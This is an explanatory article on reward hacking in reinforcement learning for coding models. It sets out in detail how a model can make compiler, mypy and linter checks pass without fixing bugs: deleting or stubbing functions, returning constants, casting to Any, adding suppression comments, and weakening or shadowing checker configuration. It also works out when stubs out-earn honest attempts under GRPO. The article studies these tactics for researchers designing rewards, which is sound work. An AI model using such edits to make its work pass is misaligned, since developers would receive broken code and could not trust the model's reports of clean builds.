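# Gaming build, type-check and lint rewards by deleting or suppressing code

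## What do compilers, type checkers and linters tell a model in training?

Coding models are language models that write and edit programs. Developers first train them to predict existing text and code, then often train them further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, many of these scores come from tools that programmers already use. A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and rejects code it cannot translate. A type checker looks for values of the wrong kind, such as text where the program needs a number. A linter looks for suspicious or untidy patterns. These tools perform static checks, meaning they examine code without running it. Each error or warning they report is a diagnostic. A clean build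 ends with a success status and no diagnostics at the level the project counts, which in many projects includes errors but not warnings.

The usual way to get a clean build is to repair the code, but deleting the code that the diagnostic points at, or hiding it from the checker, also works. A model rewarded for clean builds can learn any of these habits.

### One function, three checks

The function below should return the mean of a list of prices, or 0.0 if the list is empty. It contains several faults.

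```python
def average(prices: list[float]) -> float:
    """Return the mean price, or 0.0 for an empty list."""
    label = "mean"
    total = 0.0
    count = 1
    if not prices:
        return "0.0"
    for price in prices:
        total, count = total + price, count + 1
    return total / count
```

Before Python runs a file, its parser turns the text into a tree of grammatical parts. This function parses, but without the colon at the end of line 6, parsing would stop with the message "SyntaxError: expected ':'". LWN's *Improved error reporting for CPython 3.10—and beyond* gives this wording for recent versions of Python. A parser checks only grammar, and according to Python's *Errors and Exceptions*, a syntactically correct statement may still fail when it runs. In languages such as Java or Rust, the compiler also checks types, so "it compiles" is a stronger claim there than in Python.

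The annotations on line 1 specify a list of decimal numbers as input and one decimal number as output. Mypy, a type checker for Python, checks the code against these annotations. The quotation marks on line 7 make it return text, so mypy reports `Incompatible return value type (got "str", expected "float")`. Mypy's *Error codes enabled by default* lists this error along with others for undefined names, arguments of the wrong type and functions that end without returning a value.

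Mypy's *Common issues and solutions* describes several cases where mypy misses errors. By default, mypy does not check functions that have no annotations, so adding a number to a string passes there. It skips code that it determines to be unreachable, such as anything after a return statement. It also permits every operation on a value of type Any. Mypy's *Dynamically typed code* explains that values derived from an Any value usually have type Any too, so one Any can leave more code unchecked. A type that turns off checking in this way is an escape type; the one in TypeScript is also named any.

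Pylint, a linter for Python, flags line 3, where the function sets a variable and never uses it. The message, given in Pylint's *unused-variable / W0612*, is "Unused variable" followed by the name. Pylint's messages range from probable bugs, such as a call with too few arguments, to matters of taste, such as writing list() where [] would do. Pylint does not compare line 7 with the annotation on line 1.

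None of these tools reports the mistake on line 5, because the line is grammatical, well typed and tidy. The count starts at 1 instead of 0, so the function returns 2.0 as the average of 2.0 and 4.0, when the correct answer is 3.0. Finding the mistake requires running the function on an example with a known answer, as a unit test does.

### From a check to a reward

Reinforcement learning for code repeats a short loop. The model receives a task, such as a description of a function to write or a repository with a bug in it, and produces a rollout, which is one complete attempt at the task. A scoring program assigns the rollout a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less probable. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues,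 2023) describes an early example, PPOCoder, in which the model samples several programs for each input and a compiler or a set of unit tests scores them.

The reward is a measurable proxy for what the developers want, which is usually software that works and that other people can maintain. No single tool measures that. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) review more than fifty papers on such rewards in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* and point out that a program may compile yet fail its tests, or meet its functional requirements and still have security flaws.

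Reward hacking means earning reward by satisfying the measure without doing the intended task. Suppose the model replaces the body of the function above with the line `raise NotImplementedError`. The parser accepts the result, and so does mypy, because a function may end by raising an exception instead of returning a value. The function is now a stub, which is a function or module with the expected name and signature but no working body. A suppression leaves the faulty code in place and stops the checker from reporting the diagnostic, for example with the comment `# type: ignore` for mypy or `# noqa` for some linters. A model can get the same effect across a whole project if it has access to the checker configuration, the flags and files that decide which code the tool checks, by which rules and how strictly.

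### Four ways to turn a check into a number

The plainest reward is pass or fail. Shojaee and colleagues use this version when a task comes without unit tests:

    R = +1 if the program compiles
    R = −1 otherwise

*Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar reward in its comparison, giving 1 to code that parses and 0 to code that does not. Its models are diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. A pass-or-fail reward is coarse because a program missing one colon gets the same score as a page of nonsense.

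With unit tests available, Shojaee and colleagues switch to a ladder of outcomes:

    R = +1    if the program passes all unit tests
    R = −0.3  if it fails any unit test
    R = −0.6  if it crashes when run
    R = −1    if it does not compile

Only the lowest reward level comes from a static check, since the others require running the program. A program that moves from a compile error to a failed test gains 0.7 in reward, and moving from there to full success adds another 1.3.

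A weighted count of diagnostics gives finer steps. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, train models to write web interfaces in React, a JavaScript library, and include a score from the linter ESLint in the reward:

    R = −0.5 × F − 0.1 × E − 0.02 × W

Here F, E and W are the numbers of fatal errors, errors and warnings. One error and two warnings incur a penalty of 0.14, and a file with no diagnostics scores 0, the maximum. Yang and colleagues also penalize particular lines. Text on a flagged line receives the full penalty, text one line away receives three quarters of it, and text four lines away receives none, so the training update applies mostly to the code near the fault.

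A related version pays for the change in the count. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, scores each step that an agent takes in a codebase, and the part of the score that concerns diagnostics is:

    R_t = w × (D_(t−1) − D_t)

D_t is the number of diagnostics after step t and w is a weight. Other terms depend on how safe the edit is and how confidently the tool located the code. In Zhang's sample record, w is 0.5 and three diagnostics disappear, so the diagnostics term contributes 1.5 of the total reward of 1.924. The two counts are comparable only if they cover the same code, so Zhang normally sets this term to zero when the checked scope changes between steps.

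Pylint's own rating divides by the amount of code. Pylint's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the default formula, which in plainer notation is:

    score = 0 if there is a fatal error, and otherwise
    score = max(0, 10 − 10 × (5E + W + R + C) / S)

E counts errors, W warnings, R suggestions for restructuring, C breaches of convention and S statements. The function above has nine statements, not counting the descriptive text on line 2. If the unused-variable warning were the only finding, the score would be about 8.9, compared with 4.4 for a single error. In a file of ninety statements, the same warning would lower the score by only about 0.1. Ouyang and colleagues divide the score by ten to get a reward between 0 and 1. They also keep the Pylint version and rules the same throughout training, which is sensible because the default formula had no lower limit before version 2.13.0 and an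 old configuration file can still restore that formula.

### Why developers want these signals

Compiler and linter signals are attractive because they take little compute. Yang and colleagues call them "essentially free", whereas asking another language model to judge a program takes an extra model call for every rollout. Ouyang and colleagues found that, for one of their models, a rollout took 26.5 seconds with Pylint and 29.3 seconds with unit tests, a modest saving of roughly 9.4%. The saving could be larger for repository-level tests, which take longer to run, although Pylint also slows down as a repository grows.

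Static checks also need neither tests nor a reference solution, which plenty of code lacks. Suitable tools exist for most widely used languages. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with tools for eight of them, including Pylint for Python, ESLint for JavaScript and TypeScript, and ShellCheck for Bash. The system also makes compiler feedback available for reinforcement learning.

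These tools can also give repeatable results, whereas a language model that acts as judge may shift its standards when its developers update it. Masud and colleagues class compilation with test results as "execution" rewards, which they describe as deterministic and independent of any model. (Unlike a test, a compiler does not run the program, which matters for reward hacking.) Zhang promises identical output only for an identical copy of the code, the same tool version and the same configuration, and only if the tool itself is deterministic. Pylint's results can vary when several copies of it run in parallel, because each copy gets only some of the files and may infer less about the values in them.

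The remaining reason is less obvious and concerns the update step. Many developers use GRPO, an algorithm that compares rollouts with each other. The model makes a group of K attempts at one task, and the algorithm converts each reward R_k into an advantage:

    A_k = (R_k − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This calculation is called group normalisation. Training makes a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

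If all eight rollouts in a group fail their tests and receive 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. Ouyang and colleagues show this happening to DiffuCoder, a diffusion model for code, whose reward from tests stayed near zero throughout training with ten rollouts per task. A static check can still give failed attempts different rewards. If two of eight rollouts do not compile and six compile but fail a test, PPOCoder's reward scale gives a mean of −0.475 and a standard deviation of about 0.30. The six that compile then receive an advantage of roughly +0.58 and the other two roughly −1.73, so the update makes six wrong programs more likely.

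That is useful if the six are honest attempts, because the model is then at least moving towards code that a test can run. Group normalisation removes the scale of the reward, so dividing all eight rewards by ten would leave the advantages almost unchanged. A static check with a small weight can therefore still have a large influence, because it may be the only part of the reward that varies in a group where no rollout passes its tests. A check also stops distinguishing between rollouts once every rollout in a group passes it. In the DiffuCoder run, a simple reward for output from which code could be extracted rose quickly to nearly 1.

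### Goal, gate and shaping term

A developer can use a static check as a goal reward, a gate or a shaping term. With a goal reward, training maximises success on the check itself, as when Ouyang and colleagues train on the Pylint score alone. A gate is a condition that a rollout must meet before it can receive any other reward, and meeting it gives no reward by itself. In the same experiments, code must parse before it can receive a Pylint score. A shaping term is a smaller reward that the developer adds to the main one to guide learning before the model reaches full success, which is how Zhang intends the change in diagnostics to be used.

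Actual rewards do not always fit one of these descriptions. Like a gate, PPOCoder's ladder gives no credit for tests to a program that does not compile. But it also scores a program that compiles and then crashes 0.4 higher than one that does not compile, while a gate would score both the same.

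## Which edits make a failing check pass, and why do they work?

Passing a static check is at best a necessary condition for working code. The function `average` above would still return wrong answers even after someone cleared every mypy and Pylint diagnostic on it. Other edits repair nothing but still clear the diagnostics because of how the tools define a fault.

An empty program can pass a compile check or a linter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, trained a model on Python with the same compile reward, +1 or −1, that PPOCoder uses for tasks without tests. They point out that a string of blank characters compiles, so it earns the +1. In code completion, the model receives the beginning of a program and writes the rest, so if the beginning already compiles, the model can earn the reward by adding very little. An empty file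 also gets the top score under the ESLint penalty that Yang and colleagues use.

Most rules in a checker have the form "every call must match its signature" or "every name must have a definition". A file with no calls automatically satisfies a rule about every call. But people usually want software to contain particular things, such as a function that reads a price correctly, and a static check requires a function to exist only where other code refers to it.

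Code can also satisfy a type signature without ever returning a value. If a function is annotated as taking text and returning a decimal number, any value it returns must be a decimal number, but it doesn't have to return. An exception or an endless loop therefore satisfies the annotation. In a language that allows either, a programmer can write a stub for almost any signature without knowing what the function is for.

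An escape type such as Any makes even a stub unnecessary. Types are usually compatible in only one direction, so mypy accepts an integer where the code expects a float but rejects the reverse. Any is compatible in both directions, so code that expects a number will reject text but accept text that has first been given the type Any. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (Nsofor and Greenman, 2025) explains that with such a type, the parts of a well-typed program are no longer certified to fit together. They fit only if every value turns out to be suitable when the program runs.

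The last way to make a failing check pass is to change the checker's settings rather than the code. These settings are often in the repository that the agent is editing, so an agent that cannot satisfy a rule may be able to switch it off.

Checkers also flag code that has nothing wrong with it. In *CodeCureAgent*, Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) ran an agent on 1,000 warnings from the analysis tool SonarQube in Java projects, and the agent classed 30.4% of them as false positives. They inspected 291 of the warnings by hand and judged 91.8% of the agent's classifications of these correct. Checkers need a way to suppress false positives, and a model can use it to suppress warnings about real faults.

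### A module with three faults

The module below, `prices.py`, turns a price and a quantity into one line of an invoice. Another file, `shop.py`, imports `invoice` from it.

```python
import os

def parse_price(text: str) -> float:
    return text.strip("$")

def line_total(price: str, quantity: int) -> float:
    return parse_price(price) * quantity

def invoice(price: str, quantity: str) -> str:
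    return f"Total: {line_total(price, quantity)}"
```

Suppose that the scoring program runs mypy and the Python linter Ruff over the whole repository with their default settings. Mypy reports two errors:

```
prices.py:5: error: Incompatible return value type (got "str", expected "float")  [return-value]
prices.py:13: error: Argument 2 to "line_total" has incompatible type "str"; expected "int"  [arg-type]
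```

Ruff reports that line 1 imports `os` and nothing uses it, a finding with the code F401.

Both type errors are real bugs. `parse_price("$2.50")` removes the dollar sign but returns text, and Python multiplies text by repeating it, so `line_total("$2.50", 2)` returns `"2.502.50"`. Calling `invoice("$2.50", "2")` raises a TypeError because Python cannot multiply text by text. Wrapping the result on line 5 in `float(...)` and `quantity` on line 13 in `int(...)` fixes both bugs, and the invoice then reads "Total: 5.0". The correct fix for the unused import is to delete line 1, so a scoring program cannot treat every deletion as a shortcut.

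### Deleting the function or commenting out the line

The bluntest edit removes the function that mypy points at.

```diff
-def parse_price(text: str) -> float:
-    return text.strip("$")
```

Deleting `parse_price` removes the error on line 5, but `line_total` still calls the function, so mypy reports the missing definition as a `name-defined` error and the number of type errors stays at two. Deleting `line_total` as well reduces the number to one, because `invoice` now calls an undefined function and mypy has no signature to check its arguments against. Deleting `invoice` moves the remaining error to `shop.py`, which imports a name that `prices.py` no longer contains. Mypy reports success only after the import and the calls in `shop.py` are deleted too.

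A quicker way to make the check pass is to add one suppression comment to the line in `shop.py` that imports the deleted function. One comment is enough for the whole file because mypy, after reporting a missing name in an import, gives that name the type Any and accepts every later use. When the program runs, Python still fails on that line with an ImportError.

A deleted function is obvious in a diff, but the finished repository contains no marker where it used to be. A tool that inspects only the final state therefore can't detect the deletion unless it has information about what should be there.

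Commenting out the failing line looks gentler. In this module it does not work by itself, since a Python function needs at least one statement and a comment does not count as one. Putting `pass` below the comment satisfies the parser, but mypy then reports a missing return statement, under a code reserved for functions with empty bodies. A constant of the right type gets past both tools:

```diff
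 def parse_price(text: str) -> float:
-    return text.strip("$")
+    # return text.strip("$")
+    return 0.0
```

Every price is now zero, so `line_total("$2.50", 2)` returns 0.0 without raising an exception. This is arguably worse than the original bug because 0.0 is a plausible total. The edit disables one line, and the commented-out code remains as a trace until someone deletes it.

The same result is possible without commenting anything out. If `return 0.0` goes above the faulty line, that line becomes unreachable and mypy skips it. The unreachable part need not be so obvious. In an example from mypy, an assertion that a text attribute is None has the same effect, because mypy works out that the assertion can never hold and stops checking below it. A further variant gives the checker and the interpreter different code:

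```diff
 def parse_price(text: str) -> float:
+    if TYPE_CHECKING:
+        return 0.0
     return text.strip("$")
```

Mypy treats the constant `TYPE_CHECKING`, from Python's `typing` module, as true, but it is false when the program runs. Programmers normally use it for imports that only a type checker needs. An edit can also use it so that mypy checks a function that returns 0.0, while users get the original function with its bug. Mypy's `warn_unreachable` setting, which is off by default, reports the plain version of this edit, which has two return statements and doesn't use `TYPE_CHECKING`.

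### Stubbing the function

The line that turned `average` into a stub works on `parse_price` too:

```diff
 def parse_price(text: str) -> float:
-    return text.strip("$")
+    raise NotImplementedError
```

Mypy still checks `line_total` as before, because the signature has not changed. The other type error remains until `invoice` is stubbed out too. The module loads normally, but the first call to `parse_price` raises an exception. This shortcut fails more clearly than any of the others, and a text search for `NotImplementedError` finds it. The search also finds legitimate uses, since programmers write the same line in methods that a subclass is supposed to implement.

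Mypy's documentation lists `pass`, a literal ellipsis, a lone docstring and `raise NotImplementedError` as trivial function bodies. Mypy uses this list to reject calls that reach an unfinished abstract method through `super()`, but it does not report an ordinary function just because its body is `raise NotImplementedError`.

### Why a stub often beats deletion

Deleting a function removes the diagnostics inside it and creates new ones wherever checked code still refers to it. If the function contained d diagnostics and r references now fail, the total falls by:

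    d − r

For `parse_price`, both numbers are 1 and deletion gains nothing. A stub has no broken references, so the total falls by the full d.

If only mypy's errors are counted, Zhang's reward for removing diagnostics, with its sample weight of 0.5, gives a model that edits step by step 0.5 for stubbing `parse_price` and another 0.5 for then stubbing `invoice`. The deletions described above start with two errors and leave two, one, one and then zero, which earns 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Both routes total 1.0, but stubbing takes only two edits, and each edit earns a reward immediately.

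Replacing a function with a stub also breaks fewer tests than deleting it. A test file that imports a deleted function fails as it loads, so none of its tests run. With a stub in place, the file loads and only the tests that reach the stub fail.

The same reasoning applies to whole packages. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave agents repositories whose tests needed a package that the agents could not legitimately obtain, for instance because it was on a private server. Agents created local stubs that let the tests run without the package's original functionality. Repo2Run, one of the systems in the study, checks a setup by having the test runner collect the tests. Matter explains that this step imports the test files but does not execute the tests, so a stub that satisfies the imports can be enough to pass.

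Deleting code is more likely to make a check pass when no other checked code refers to it. If `shop.py` did not exist, removing `invoice` would clear an error without causing another. A checker can also miss a reference. Joos and colleagues give a Java example in which SonarQube flags a private field as unused and the SonarQube documentation advises removing it. Removing the field breaks the program because the class relies on Lombok, a library that generates constructors and other routine code from the fields. A later version of SonarQube handles this case.

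### Removing the types

Since mypy compares code with annotations, removing an annotation can remove the error.

```diff
-def parse_price(text: str) -> float:
+def parse_price(text):
     return text.strip("$")
```

Mypy now skips the body and treats the function's result as Any. `line_total` then multiplies an Any value and returns the product as a decimal number, which mypy also allows. Because `line_total` still has its own annotation, mypy treats its result as a decimal number in every caller, and the mistake stays hidden. The edit doesn't change how the program behaves.

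Removing one annotation is enough to clear each type error. If you delete only `: str` from `text`, its type becomes Any and the error on line 5 disappears. Deleting `: str` from `quantity` in `invoice` clears the other error.

Mypy's output sometimes shows that it skipped a function body. In an example from Code Maven, an unannotated function assigns a number to a variable annotated as text. Mypy prints a note that it does not check the bodies of unannotated functions by default, followed by "Success: no issues found in 1 source file". With the option `--check-untyped-defs`, it reports the bad assignment.

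That option would not reveal either bug in `prices.py`, because mypy would treat the unannotated arguments as Any and accept a call to `strip` on them. `--disallow-untyped-defs` does catch the edit, because it reports any function with missing or incomplete annotations. Neither option is on by default. Mypy 2.0, released in May (mypy, 2026), tightened two other defaults but not these, and the notes for mypy 2.2 and 2.3 list no change to them.

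Removed annotations are hard to spot later because the result looks like ordinary untyped Python and contains no special word to search for.

A cast keeps the signature intact and overrides the type of a single value:

```diff
+from typing import Any, cast
...
-    return text.strip("$")
+    return cast(Any, text.strip("$"))
```

When the program runs, `cast` returns the value unchanged, so `parse_price` still returns text. Mypy stops checking one expression but still treats the function's result as a decimal number everywhere else. Writing `cast(float, ...)` has the same effect, and a search for `Any` won't find it.

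A small mypy example shows the harm. A variable that mypy has inferred to be an integer is assigned a string through a value typed `Any`. Mypy reports no error and still treats the variable as an integer, so it also accepts the next line, which adds 1 to the variable and would fail at run time.

A count of escape types such as Any is weak evidence of gaming unless it is compared with normal practice. Nsofor and Greenman found 28,478 occurrences of Any in 221 Python projects that use mypy. Some are there because mypy's types can't easily describe the code. For example, 6,831 signatures use Any for the values of a dictionary, often because different keys hold different kinds of value. Others are easy to replace. One function in their sample always raises an exception but declares Any as its return type, even though there is a more exact type for functions that never return.

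### Suppressing the diagnostics

Three comments clear all three findings in `prices.py`.

```diff
-import os
+import os  # noqa
...
-    return text.strip("$")
+    return text.strip("$")  # type: ignore
...
-    return f"Total: {line_total(price, quantity)}"
+    return f"Total: {line_total(price, quantity)}"  # type: ignore
```

Python ignores comments, so `invoice("$2.50", "2")` still raises the same TypeError. Without a code, each comment suppresses every diagnostic from its tool on that line, including any that a later edit introduces. Both tools also accept a narrower form that names a code, such as `# type: ignore[return-value]` or `# noqa: F401`. Mypy's documentation recommends its narrower form because it is less likely to hide an unexpected error and records what the comment is for.

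A comment that suppresses an error on one line can also hide errors on many other lines. If mypy cannot find an imported module, it reports an error on the import line. Suppressing that error gives the module the type Any, according to mypy's documentation, so every call to the module then passes the type check.

A comment at the top of a file can suppress errors throughout it. `# mypy: ignore-errors` hides all of mypy's ordinary errors in the file. A plain `# type: ignore` in the same position makes mypy ignore the file's contents. If the `prices` module starts with that comment, `shop.py` may get an error because `prices` appears to have no `invoice`. For linters, Thinking in Types' *Z09 Appendix Error Suppression* lists `# ruff: noqa` and `# flake8: noqa` as the comments that skip an entire file. It also shows that `# type: ignore` followed by `# noqa` silences both mypy and a linter on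 one line. In the opposite order, mypy does not recognise its comment.

These comments are easy to find because each contains a fixed phrase, but it is harder to decide which are justified. Mypy's option `--warn-unused-ignores` reports only comments that have no error to suppress, so it misses every comment that is hiding a real bug. Astral, the company behind Ruff, offers some guidance through rule categories that are still in preview. It says programmers should try to fix "correctness" findings instead of suppressing them, while "suspicious" findings may occasionally deserve a suppression.

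### Excluding the file or relaxing the configuration

An agent with access to the configuration can leave `prices.py` untouched and tell mypy to skip it:

```diff
 [mypy]
+exclude = prices\.py$
```

In this repository the edit fails. Mypy applies `exclude` only while it searches directories for files to check. It still follows imports, and `shop.py` imports `prices`, so both errors come back. A section for the individual module does work:

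```diff
+[mypy-prices]
+ignore_errors = True
```

This hides every error in the module except fatal ones, such as syntax errors. Setting `follow_imports = skip` for an excluded module also replaces the module with Any, so mypy no longer checks how other files use it.

Adding a file can have a similar effect. Mypy accepts interface files ending in `.pyi`, which list signatures without bodies. Mypy calls these "stub files", but they are not stubs in the sense used here, because the real code still exists and runs. If `prices.pyi` sits next to `prices.py`, mypy reads the interface and ignores the implementation. Three lines of signatures would clear both type errors, and mypy would still check `shop.py` against those signatures, whether or not they match the real code. Library maintainers have good reasons to supply such files, so the presence of one is not proof of gaming.

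The broadest edit switches off a rule for the whole project:

```diff
 [mypy]
+disable_error_code = return-value, arg-type
```

Mypy now accepts wrong return values and wrong arguments in every file, including any added later. Ruff's `ignore` setting similarly turns off a rule everywhere, and `per-file-ignores` turns it off for chosen files. These edits don't change how the program runs, and the only trace is a line or two in a file that a reviewer of `prices.py` might not open.

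Some settings also make it easier for stubs to pass. With mypy's `strict_optional` turned off, which the mypy documentation calls "evil", None is compatible with every type, so `return None` becomes a valid body for `parse_price` and almost any other function.

A less obvious edit is to add a mypy configuration file, which can weaken the check without changing any existing line. Mypy looks for `mypy.ini` before `pyproject.toml` and never merges the two. If a project keeps its strict settings in `pyproject.toml`, adding a `mypy.ini` that contains only the heading `[mypy]` makes mypy ignore them and use its defaults.

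The other route is to put settings in comments inside a source file. Mypy gives these comments precedence over all other settings, including command-line options, so a model can override a training script's strict options by adding a comment at the top of the file. Locking the configuration file alone would not prevent this.

### The same edits in other languages

Most of these shortcuts have counterparts elsewhere, although the match is not always exact.

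| Edit | TypeScript | Rust | Java | C or C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub the body | `throw new Error("TODO")` | `todo!()` | `throw new UnsupportedOperationException();` | `abort();` |
| Get around the types | `as any` | `transmute` in an `unsafe` block | a raw type, such as `List` for `List<String>` | a pointer cast through `void *` |
| Silence one place | `// @ts-ignore` | `#[allow(unused_variables)]` | `@SuppressWarnings("unchecked")` | `#pragma GCC diagnostic ignored "-Wunused-variable"` |
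| Silence a wider area | `// @ts-nocheck` | `#![allow(warnings)]` | `@SuppressWarnings` on the class, or `-Xlint:none` | `-w` |
| Loosen the settings | `"strict": false` | remove `-D warnings` | remove `-Werror` | remove `-Werror` |
| Leave code out of the build | `exclude` in `tsconfig.json` | delete a line such as `mod parser;` | an exclude pattern in Gradle or Maven | drop the file from the build list, or wrap the code in `#if 0` |

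Languages differ mainly in whether a suppression can silence a type error. TypeScript's compiler removes the types and produces JavaScript, so it can ignore a type error and still produce a program. `@ts-nocheck` therefore works on type errors much as mypy's comments do. Compilers for Rust, Java and C need the types to generate code. `#[allow(...)]` and `@SuppressWarnings` silence lints and warnings, but neither makes a badly typed function compile. To get past a genuine compile error in those languages, a model has to change the code by stubbing it, casting the value or leaving it out. Where a project treats warnings as errors, the settings in the fifth row matter too.

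Rust, Java and C all let stubs compile. In Rust, `todo!()` has a special type for expressions that never produce a value, and the compiler accepts it in place of almost any other type. One exception is a function that returns `impl Iterator`, because the compiler needs a real iterator to work out the concrete type. In Java, a stub can throw `UnsupportedOperationException`, which is exempt from the usual rule that methods must declare the exceptions they throw. Many C compilers only warn when a function that should return a number has an empty body, so a stub may need no code at all.

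Bypassing the type checker has very different consequences at run time in different languages. In TypeScript, a value that passes through `any` keeps its real type and may cause trouble much later. Java checks the type again when the program takes a value out of a raw list and uses it as a string, and throws an exception if it isn't one. Rust's `transmute` and C's pointer casts reinterpret the bytes in memory, which can corrupt data or crash the program in ways that are hard to trace.

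Leaving a module out of the build, like deleting a function, breaks any references to it. When a C program calls a function from a missing file, each remaining file may compile, but the linker, which joins the compiled pieces, stops with an error. A static library isn't linked when it is built, so its build can succeed with the hard part missing. In Rust, if `mod parser;` is deleted, the compiler never opens `parser.rs`, so that file could contain anything. TypeScript's `exclude`, like mypy's, doesn't keep a file out of the check if another file imports it.

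### One measure of the gap

*SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that install the packages a repository needs, shows how far a static check can diverge from what happens at run time. EnvBench, an earlier benchmark with its own setup tool, judges Python setups by running the type checker pyright and looking for missing imports. On 100 Python repositories, 90% of EnvBench's setups passed that check, but only 38% passed when a language-model agent entered each environment and checked whether the dependencies could be imported.

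A static checker can resolve an import once it finds a suitable file, but Python also has to execute that file. The file may load a compiled library, import other packages or require a particular version of a dependency, and any of those steps can fail.

Nobody in this comparison trained a model to satisfy pyright, so the 52-percentage-point gap arose without any pressure to exploit it. The size of the gap is specific to this setting, because the repositories came from a pool of challenging cases, a language model carried out the stricter check, and missing packages are a different problem from type errors or untidy code. Zhou and colleagues also reported gaps outside EnvBench. Across three specialised setup tools, success rates based on the tools' own signals, such as an install command finishing without an error, were 23 to 52 points higher than pass rates under independent checking.

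## When does a stub earn more than an honest attempt?

Training makes a shortcut more common only if the shortcut earns more reward than the model's other attempts at the same task. A correct program normally earns more than a stub when the model can already solve the task, but if the model usually fails, the result depends on whether a stub scores higher than a failed honest attempt.

### The break-even pass rate

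PPOCoder's reward scheme is a useful test case because several groups have used the same four values. A program earns +1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing any test, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. These values appear in *CodeRL* (2022), an earlier system that trained models on unit-test results, and later in *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) and *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

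Suppose that a model's honest attempts at some task pass 5% of the time, fail a test 35% of the time, crash 20% of the time and fail to compile 40% of the time. Their average reward is:

    0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × (−0.3) + 0.20 × (−0.6) + 0.40 × (−1) = −0.575

A stub that compiles, runs and returns a wrong constant always gets a reward of −0.3. It never solves the task, but its reward is 0.275 higher than the average for an honest attempt.

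The general condition needs three quantities. Let p be the honest pass rate, F the average reward of honest attempts that fail, and s the reward of the stub. Honest attempts average p + (1 − p) × F, so the stub earns more when:

    p < (s − F) / (1 − F)

In the example, F is −0.625 / 0.95, or about −0.658, so the threshold is 0.358 / 1.658, or about 22%. If the failures keep the same proportions, stubbing earns more reward than an honest attempt until the model's success rate passes that threshold.

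The threshold depends heavily on how the honest attempts fail. If every failure were a compile error, F would be −1 and the threshold would rise to 35%. If every failure were a failed test, F would equal s and the threshold would be zero. A stub helps only by avoiding compile errors and crashes, so a model that always writes running code gains nothing from it under this ladder. The incentive to stub should be stronger in Rust or Java, where it is harder to get code to compile, than in Python.

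The reward also depends on the type of stub. A function that raises `NotImplementedError` crashes when a test calls it and gets −0.6, slightly less than the honest average of −0.575. Its threshold is only about 3.5%. The ladder therefore gives a higher reward to `return 0.0`, even though raising an error makes the missing implementation easier to notice.

Pass rates below 22% are common on hard problems. Dou and colleagues tested the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct on competition-style problems before training it with this ladder in their multi-language sandbox. On a single attempt, it solved 9.4% of the problems in Python and between 2.4% and 10.5% in each of the eight languages. GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time, solved 39.3% in Python. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but Ouyang and colleagues point out that the standard for a hard task rises as models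 improve, so very low pass rates can return on harder problems.

More partial credit raises the break-even pass rate, at which honest attempts earn as much as a stub. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives 0.2 for Python that parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. `print(0)` therefore earns 0.6 even if it passes no test. If attempts that fail one test fail them all, honest attempts with the rates above would average about 0.30, and the break-even pass rate would be about 46%.

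Liu and colleagues also reward partial success, with a term that rises with the share of tests passed:

    R = −0.3 + 1.3 × (tests passed / all tests)

A stub that returns a constant can pass some tests by luck. If one of five tests for `average` uses an empty list, `return 0.0` passes that test and earns −0.04. Partial credit therefore favours a stub that returns a common answer over one that returns an unlikely answer. It also helps honest programs that are nearly right, so it does not always favour the stub over an honest attempt.

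### What group normalisation does to the gap

These averages show which behaviour earns more, but GRPO trains on each rollout's advantage within its group. Consider a group of eight with six compile errors and two stubs. The mean reward is −0.825 and the standard deviation is about 0.303, so each stub has an advantage of:

    (−0.3 + 0.825) / 0.303 ≈ +1.73

Each compile error gets an advantage of about −0.58. If the two stubs were instead correct programs that scored +1, the mean would be −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866. Each correct program's advantage would be 1.5 / 0.866, which is again +1.73, so the update favours the two stubs as strongly as it would favour two correct programs.

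This happens in any group with only two reward values. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the advantages for rewards of 0 and 1, where q is the share of rollouts with the higher reward:

    higher reward: +√((1 − q) / q)
    lower reward:  −√(q / (1 − q))

Neither expression depends on the size of the gap. The result also holds for rewards of −1 and −0.3 because, as *ViRA* (2026) proves, GRPO's advantages stay the same when all the rewards in a group are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. When q is 2/8, the first expression gives √3, or about 1.73. A single stub among seven compile errors gets a larger advantage of √7, or about 2.65.

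*RLPF* (2026), which trains models to write fast code, uses much smaller reward steps. A program that does not compile gets 0, and one that runs but produces the wrong output gets 0.10. If six programs in a group of eight do not compile and the other two run but produce the wrong output, those two still get an advantage of +1.73.

Other methods preserve more of the difference between a stub and a correct program. *CodeRL*, which is older, subtracts the reward of a baseline program, which the model writes by always choosing its most probable next token. If the baseline does not compile, a stub scores +0.7 and a correct program +2. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the groups of eight above, it would give a stub +0.525 and a correct program +1.5. Under both methods,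 a correct program scores almost three times as much as a stub.

Under ordinary GRPO, too, a correct rollout changes the advantage of the stubs in its group. In the table, every group of eight has two stubs, and correct programs replace compile errors.

| Correct programs | Compile errors | Advantage of a correct program | Advantage of a stub | Advantage of a compile error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
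| 0 | 6 | none in group | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 5 | +2.37 | +0.41 | −0.64 |
| 2 | 4 | +1.62 | +0.03 | −0.83 |
| 3 | 3 | +1.23 | −0.26 | −1.06 |

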